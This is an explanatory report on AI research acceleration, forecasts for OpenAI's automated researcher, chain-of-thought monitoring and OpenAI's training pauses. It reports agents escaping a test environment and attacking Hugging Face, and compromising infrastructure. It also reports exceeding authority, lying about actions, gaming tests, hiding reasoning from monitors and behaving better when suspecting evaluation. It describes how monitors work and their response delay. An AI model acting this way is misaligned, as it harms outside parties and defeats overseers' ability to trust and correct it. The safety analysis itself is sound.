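METR staff tried to measure the speed-up by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is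 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models for benchmarks less than its competitors do.

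METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic improved its models twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would have improved them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached these judgements.

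Nostalgebraist thinks agents may have had little to do with the acceleration. Progress in Anthropic's models did not accelerate in 2024, when progress in OpenAI's did, but it accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, which would explain why each company's trend accelerated only once. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The objection is serious for anyone who sees only the public scores. METR saw internal evidence and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, which is some evidence against the objection, but METR called that judgement substantially uncertain.

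Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its private estimate. In August the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible compared with the uncertainty, but it can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

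By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although agents were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This is what one would expect if the bottleneck argument is right.

Google DeepMind was assessing itself, though, and finding a significant speed-up would have been awkward. Its safety framework sets alert levels for automated and accelerated research, and the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google DeepMind's finding covers the research process as a whole, so it doesn't rule out large time savings on particular tasks.

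## What an autonomous researcher by March 2028 would require

OpenAI's second target is a system that can deliver larger research projects by itself. It would have to stay productive for much longer than today's agents and make many of the decisions that people now make for them. For several years, researchers have tracked the length of tasks that AI can handle, so they can at least extrapolate the trend. They know much less about how well AI makes research decisions.

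### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve of its chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs.

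The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is less than three and a half working days, so *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) is generous in describing it as about a working week.

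At that rate, the horizon would double about 4.4 times in the 16 months to March 2028. It would grow nearly 22-fold, to about 590 hours, or roughly 15 working weeks. A human researcher can finish a substantial project in that time. This estimate depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Horizon in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 130 hours (3 weeks) |
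| 4 months | Press descriptions of METR's earlier chart | 430 hours (11 weeks) |
| 3.6 months | METR's report of November 2026 | 590 hours (15 weeks) |
| 2.5 months | Hypothetical further acceleration | 2,300 hours (57 weeks) |

The doubling time could shorten further if agents speed up AI research. It could also lengthen, because some of the recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of computing power to a much larger one, and a company can't repeat that step once reinforcement learning takes up much of its computing budget.

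A few months of data can be a poor guide to the rest of the year, as one forecast from early 2026 shows. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's next model came only two and a half months after that one and reached about 12 hours in February, so she concluded that her forecast was too low. METR's November figure is close to her original prediction, though the comparison is loose because the new tasks are harder.

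### Problems with the extrapolation

METR doesn't know exactly how long people need for its longest tasks. When it revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months, which would make a forecast for March 2028 less precise but not invalidate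 it.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from two minutes to thirty with little real improvement. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the more recent growth in time horizons reflects more real improvement. Nobody has enough data to tell whether this pattern continues between 27 and 590 hours.

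To collect that data by timing two people on each of fifty 590-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 59,000 hours of skilled work, about 30 years of full-time work for one person. If models do reach such a horizon by March 2028, the figure will depend almost entirely on guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

A 50% success rate is also low for a researcher that works alone. In OpenAI's October figures, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by a little over a third. If METR's tasks followed the same pattern, a model that completed half of all 590-hour tasks would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 70 hours, or less than two weeks of work.

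The most serious problem is that METR's headline figure covers tasks that can be clearly scored, mostly in software. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to work that is harder to check, because the evidence for that acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted.

OpenAI's own data allow a rough forecast for messier work. If the odds of success change smoothly with task length, the company's agents could complete half of all 55-minute tasks without help in March 2026, and half of all tasks of about two hours and 20 minutes in October. This means the task length doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, it would reach about 25 hours, or three working days, by March 2028, instead of 15 weeks.

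This calculation may be too pessimistic, since some requests are impossible and staff may have begun to delegate harder work. Seven months is also a short period to extrapolate from. But these are the tasks OpenAI's researchers actually want done, and the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than twenty. Naam reached a similar view of the agents' current ability. Faisal reports that, by Naam's adjusted estimate, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

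### What task length leaves out

The long tasks in METR's set come with a goal and a way to score the result. An autonomous researcher would often have neither, so it would have to choose a worthwhile question, work from a vague brief, recognise which results matter and give up on failing approaches.

METR has begun to test how well models choose research questions. It asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. This is real research work, because a good evaluation measures something that people need to know and don't already. METR's staff judged the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

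They are improving, though. METR rated recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, so it is unclear whether one more year of progress at that rate would be enough or whether three or four might be needed. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

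Knowing when to give up is harder to test. OpenAI warned in its 2025 case studies of scientists working with GPT-5 that the model could follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrected it. In a programming task, a failed test eventually exposes such a mistake, but an experiment rarely exposes it as clearly, because a researcher can nearly always blame a bad result on the learning rate, the data or the size of the model, and try again. Good scientists stop long before they have ruled out every such explanation. An agent can waste months of computing power if it stops too late, but it will miss ideas that needed one more adjustment if it stops too early.

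### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on several of these abilities by giving them its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI grades the results by hand against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

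*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the previous round in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points and OpenAI's gained none.

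A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, since they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor could spot this mistake in a few minutes, but an autonomous researcher might design its next ten experiments to investigate a weakness that didn't exist.

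In November's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be a problem for the 2028 system, which Pachocki pictured as many agents working together. If agents review one another's experiments and all favour the same kind of flawed report, extra reviewers won't catch many more errors.

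The test is small, and Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes the headline result look worse. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it drops every task that models master, no model will ever meet the standard on the rest. The models' errors of judgement are therefore more informative than the score of zero.

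### What the results in mathematics show

OpenAI's models have done far better in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten unpublished research problems of the First Proof challenge. It judged at least five of the ten proofs likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had initially judged a sixth likely to be correct too, but withdrew that judgement after experts examined the proof. OpenAI estimated that a university department in the right fields could conceivably have solved many of the problems in a week.

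OpenAI's researchers gave the model limited help. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. The company admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

In another result, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, so the result answers a common doubt about AI research, that models can only recombine what experts already believe.

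Progress has also been fast. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes Noam Brown's comment that the company had tried others without success, including the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Scientific American reported that by September the company had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, the subject of one of those prizes, can break down.

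All these problems had precise statements, and mathematicians already considered most of them important. It can be hard to tell whether a model chose even the approach on its own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on Navier-Stokes after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

Mathematics also has a kind of certainty that AI research lacks. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm an argument that people don't yet understand. One of the August proofs extended a paper by a researcher who, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, calls the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque" but presumes that the proof is correct. No program can similarly confirm that a new training method will improve the next large model.

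That confidence has to come from experiments, and their results are noisy. Suppose test scores from identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and a new method adds half a point. A researcher would need about 32 runs with the method and 32 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. That may be affordable with small models, but OpenAI can't train its largest model 64 times, so someone has to judge from small runs whether the gain will hold at full size.

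The mathematical results are therefore good evidence about how well an agent would do AI research with a measurable goal, such as the search for better pretraining methods, but much weaker evidence about how well it would decide whether a strange pattern in a model's behaviour deserves a month of study.

### Forecasts for 2028

In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the 2028 target but gave no probability of meeting it. Pachocki is confident largely because more computing power has long improved AI models, and because of what he saw the models do in mathematics. According to The Decoder, in the spring he called AI progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps ahead. The Decoder also noted that a growing number of researchers consider language models a dead end.

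The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress than OpenAI does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used several methods to forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. That is considerably more demanding than OpenAI's target.

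| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each capability point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

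The methods are less independent than the table suggests, since several use data from the same company. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason they changed their minds. They infer from it that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the probability of such a speed-up by November was below 4%. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the old forecast. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic improves its models only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

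In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the same assessment. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Naam argued on 21 November that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied models could handle tasks more than 100 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal data show, and that the gap had roughly tripled since June. Anson Ho of Epoch AI was also more cautious. When he tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task he gave it, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

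Naam's evidence is closer to the job that OpenAI wants to automate, because it comes from tasks that working researchers delegated, but it covers only a short period. The faster forecasts account for the possibility that agents accelerate their own improvement, which his comparison leaves out, but they depend on an estimate whose supporting evidence is mostly secret. On either view, it seems plausible that by March 2028 OpenAI will have a system that completes long projects with measurable goals, but a system that can be trusted with vague goals by then would need faster progress in judgement than anyone has yet measured.

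### Signs to look for in 2027

OpenAI could show whether it is on course by publishing success rates for longer tasks. It has not defined a "larger research project", but suppose one takes a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours. For OpenAI's agents to complete half of such projects without help by March 2028, the length of the tasks they can handle would have to double about every 2.8 months from October 2026, compared with every five months on the rough estimate above. At the faster rate, they would complete half of all week-long tasks by about September 2027. At the slower rate, they would by then complete half of the tasks that take a person about a day and a half.

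Judgement needs a different test. OpenAI could ask agents and researchers to propose projects from the same vague brief, hide who wrote each proposal, and fund the ones its research leads preferred. If the agents' projects won funding and improved the models about as often as the researchers' projects did, that would be a strong sign of progress. It would be a smaller sign if METR's staff adopted an evaluation that a model had designed without help, or if a model met Epoch AI's standard for planning a research project.

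A rising time horizon would not be enough. METR's time horizon for checkable tasks would pass 250 hours by November 2027 if its current trend continued. If OpenAI's researchers still had to correct their agents on most successful day-long tasks at that point, the company would have excellent research interns but would probably miss its March 2028 target.

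## How OpenAI monitors its agents and why it paused training

If an agent works for weeks without correction, its mistakes and misconduct can go unnoticed for weeks, because nobody has time to read everything it does. OpenAI's main solution has been to have other AI models read the agent's written reasoning. This monitoring became less reliable in 2026, the same year the company's agents attacked an outside business and OpenAI paused part of its training.

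### Reading the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, one model reads the reasoning that another model writes before producing a result, and looks for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to alter a test instead of fixing the program. The method relies on training that rewards the result, such as code that runs correctly, and leaves the reasoning unsupervised.

Leaving a model's reasoning unsupervised is important because penalising bad reasoning can teach the model to conceal it. Suppose a model writes that it can't fix a bug and will make the test pass anyway. If training penalised that sentence, the model could improve its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing the sentence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their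 intent. If training never scores the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to disguise it.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users mainly to shield it from long-term pressure to supervise it. A secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on it.

Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models behave in situations that their training didn't cover, and an agent on a long project will meet many such situations with no person watching. He therefore considers the ability to check a model's behaviour arguably even more important, for now, than the methods that align it.

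This kind of monitoring should also work well on long projects. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from its written reasoning, so an agent planning a month of experiments would have to write down a good deal of its plan. But misconduct that takes little thought, such as deleting a file with a single command, may not show up in the written reasoning beforehand.

Even supporters of the method doubted that it would last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity". Its co-authors included Pachocki, Chen and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

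### Why the method is becoming less reliable

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

One problem is that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and with commands to tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, so it can no longer separate them cleanly from the reasoning it wants to leave alone. For example, if training rewards an agent for sending its supervisor reassuring progress reports, the agent may also start to reason in a reassuring way.

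Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. This complicates OpenAI's plan for longer tasks, which also relies on better pretraining.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and asked a second model questions about what Astra had done. OpenAI gave the second model Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and checked the answers against the known facts.

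In its basic form, the score multiplies the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall drop came from Astra writing out less of its reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of reasoning of similar length. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally scored lower.

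OpenAI also tested how well the models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this much control could in principle write misleading reasoning, though it may not be inclined to.

The company is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that training did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and the increase correlated with what the model could do without written reasoning.

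OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a difficult task inside ordinary, unrelated text. The risk may therefore be mostly limited to misconduct that requires little reasoning, whereas subtly sabotaging a month-long research project would probably require a lot.

The most worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Without such instructions, Astra generally behaved better than Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's own Codex tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, which had become less informative, so Astra may have been flagged less often partly because it wrote less about what it was doing.

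Tests that score what a model does are better evidence, and Astra also outperformed Sol on them. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol, when neither model was given OpenAI's usual rules about when to ask for approval. With the rules, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

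A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found a higher rate in its own tests of Astra. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

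In the AI Security Institute's simulated security exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulations, so it is unclear how it would behave in a real system. Still, the result suggests that vague instructions make agents harder to keep within limits as well as harder to train. This is especially relevant to an autonomous researcher, because a system that has to work from a one-sentence brief will meet situations that nobody thought to prohibit.

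### Possible remedies

OpenAI is trying to find out whether, in future training runs, it can reverse the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how different training goals interact with test-time compute will make reasoning easier to monitor. The company is also looking for ways to train models to be easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things. This is difficult because any reward for reasoning that looks honest may also go to reasoning that isn't.

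Another approach, activation monitoring, depends less on the model's words. A detector examines the numerical activity inside the neural network for patterns associated with misconduct. Pachocki wants to combine this with chain-of-thought monitoring. He also mentions "confessions", in which a model separately reports whether it followed its instructions.

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring deteriorate further "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. The promise would be much easier to check if OpenAI published a number for that limit.

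OpenAI already uses some of these ideas. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Activation detectors check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full history of the task. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the agent.

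OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a problem, so an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone stops it. That may be soon enough to save a training run, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Monitoring therefore doesn't replace secure environments that limit what an agent can reach.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If that rate applied to researchers' everyday agents, monitoring the median researcher's agents in October would have cost about $480 a day on top of the $2,400 for the agents themselves.

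### The pauses of July and August

When OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run or other use of models with tools.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are separate spaces where programs can run, and agents in training need them to try out code, so reinforcement learning dropped sharply. OpenAI soon restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and its teams had to adapt their work to them.

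The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. Other research continued under stronger controls, including some work on Astra. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning experiments with Astra-class models were used to test safety and security improvements.

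On 7 August, OpenAI also required Astra to run in more secure research environments, because preliminary tests suggested that the model might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

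By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but many Astra workloads had not yet moved to the secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. Pachocki, who would soon call for slowdowns across the industry, told reporters that day that he felt "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

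OpenAI disclosed far more about these restrictions than companies usually do about their internal research. However, Kahn reported that evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI reported in its September post that the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

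These percentages are enough to estimate the effect on the total. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 GPUs before the restrictions. They lost about 59, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. If 50 GPUs was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293.

| Models | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 | −59 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +50 |
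| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

Astra's share of the computing power fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's figures cover only one week, and only the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway, as teams recovered from the July shutdown. But some researchers also told OpenAI they had found other uses for the processors they could no longer use for Astra.

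The restrictions were meant to make work on Astra secure, so the move to other models doesn't mean they failed. But slowing one model is a poor way to slow AI research as a whole, because a researcher who can't test a new training method on Astra can test it on a weaker model and apply it to Astra once the restrictions ease. Astra may therefore be delayed for less time than its experiments were on hold.

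How much computing power is in use is also an imperfect measure of progress. Some questions arise only in the strongest models, and the experiments that replaced the Astra runs may have been less valuable. If they had been just as valuable, OpenAI would have had little reason to use Astra for the original experiments.

The July shutdown had a different effect because many kinds of training relied on the same container service. Without it, researchers could not simply switch to another model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. A policy meant to slow research overall would therefore have to limit something all the models share, such as total computing power, or reserve the freed processors for safety work. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how companies use the computing power that new controls free up.

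### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for which safeguards are required at each level of dangerous capability. Version 2, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026, but it has used version 2's thresholds for its recent models.

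| Level | Definition for AI self-improvement | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | An impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical | "Fully automated AI R&D": either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

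A generation here means an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. At the Critical rate, the company would make an improvement of that size in about four weeks.

GPT-6 Astra scored below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on the test that the company considered an early sign of research ability. The test consisted of 41 real faults from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of solving 32. Each fault is worth 2.4 percentage points, so solving one or two more could affect whether a model reaches the threshold.

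By November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, while GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, was below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### How the thresholds compare with the two targets

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had a research intern, three days after reporting that Astra was below the indicative threshold for High. The company therefore seems to consider its intern less capable than the High assistant. The job titles fit this, since a mid-career engineer has much more experience than an intern.

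But OpenAI defines the intern standard by the tasks a system can do, and the High standard by how much a model helps every researcher. A system could fix very difficult faults and still fall short of High if only a tenth of the staff used it. A model that was no better than an intern at any single task might still have a High impact if each researcher could run dozens of copies. OpenAI's debugging test mainly measures what the model can do. The usage and success data in the company's September and November reports would be more direct evidence of its impact.

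The automated AI researcher may fall between High and Critical or meet the definition of Critical. Pachocki's original phrase for it, "fully automated", nearly matches the framework's wording for Critical self-improvement. If OpenAI built that system, its policy might require the company to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But a system that did only "a significant fraction" of the research, the milder goal of June 2026, could remain below Critical.

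Whether such agents would be "superhuman" depends on the definition. An agent that completed a month-long project about as well as an ordinary scientist would not be superhuman in the usual sense. A thousand such agents might still speed up research fivefold, which would satisfy the other definition if the speed-up lasted. By the bottleneck formula, agents would have to take over at least 80% of the work to make research five times faster, even if they did their share instantly. If they did their share ten times faster, it would have to be about 89%.

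The Critical threshold is less useful as a warning because the speed-up must last for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could make about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before confirming that it had crossed the threshold. The other definition could give earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had an agreed test for a superhuman research scientist.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. It notes that Anthropic had used a twofold speed-up instead of a fivefold one. It also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety report without outside evaluators.

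The essay proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. If two months means about 330 hours of work, models would reach that threshold around December 2027 on METR's November trend, shortly before OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher. The threshold would be independent and easy to state, but hard to measure because the tasks would be so long.

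Astra's release is a precedent for what a halt might involve. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, the framework also requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and later confirmed that it had. Before releasing the model on 3 September, OpenAI paused some work, continued other work in more secure environments and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. The rule therefore set a condition that OpenAI could meet within a month.

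This condition is reasonable if the safeguards work, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are good enough, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee. The decision would be harder for Critical self-improvement, because the safeguards would have to keep people in control of a system that was doing the research itself. Those safeguards would presumably have to include reliable monitoring.

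### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to introduce it in ChatGPT and Codex in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. Both matter for unsupervised research because an agent that exceeds its authority can damage systems outside its project, and a supervisor who receives a false report may approve work that was never done.

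Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That improvement would have been progress towards OpenAI's 2028 target, but the company withheld the model the day before Altman told developers that OpenAI had an AI research intern. The reasons Jain gave concerned the model's behaviour, not a new level of dangerous capability, which suggests that the framework's capability thresholds are not the only thing that can stop a release.

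OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two to seven weeks after it had planned to release the shelved model.

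## The arguments for automating AI research and for slowing it

OpenAI is building an automated researcher even though its own agents attacked another company and their reasoning is getting harder to monitor. In September OpenAI admitted that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". Its reasons for continuing come mainly from the June plan and *An Alien Mind*, and together they make roughly this argument:

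1. Alignment is a hard research problem.
2. People working alone will not solve it in time.
3. AI researchers can help them solve it.
4. Defending the world against dangerous AI will take powerful, aligned AI.
5. A laboratory that doesn't automate its research will fall behind the leaders and lose its influence over how AI develops.

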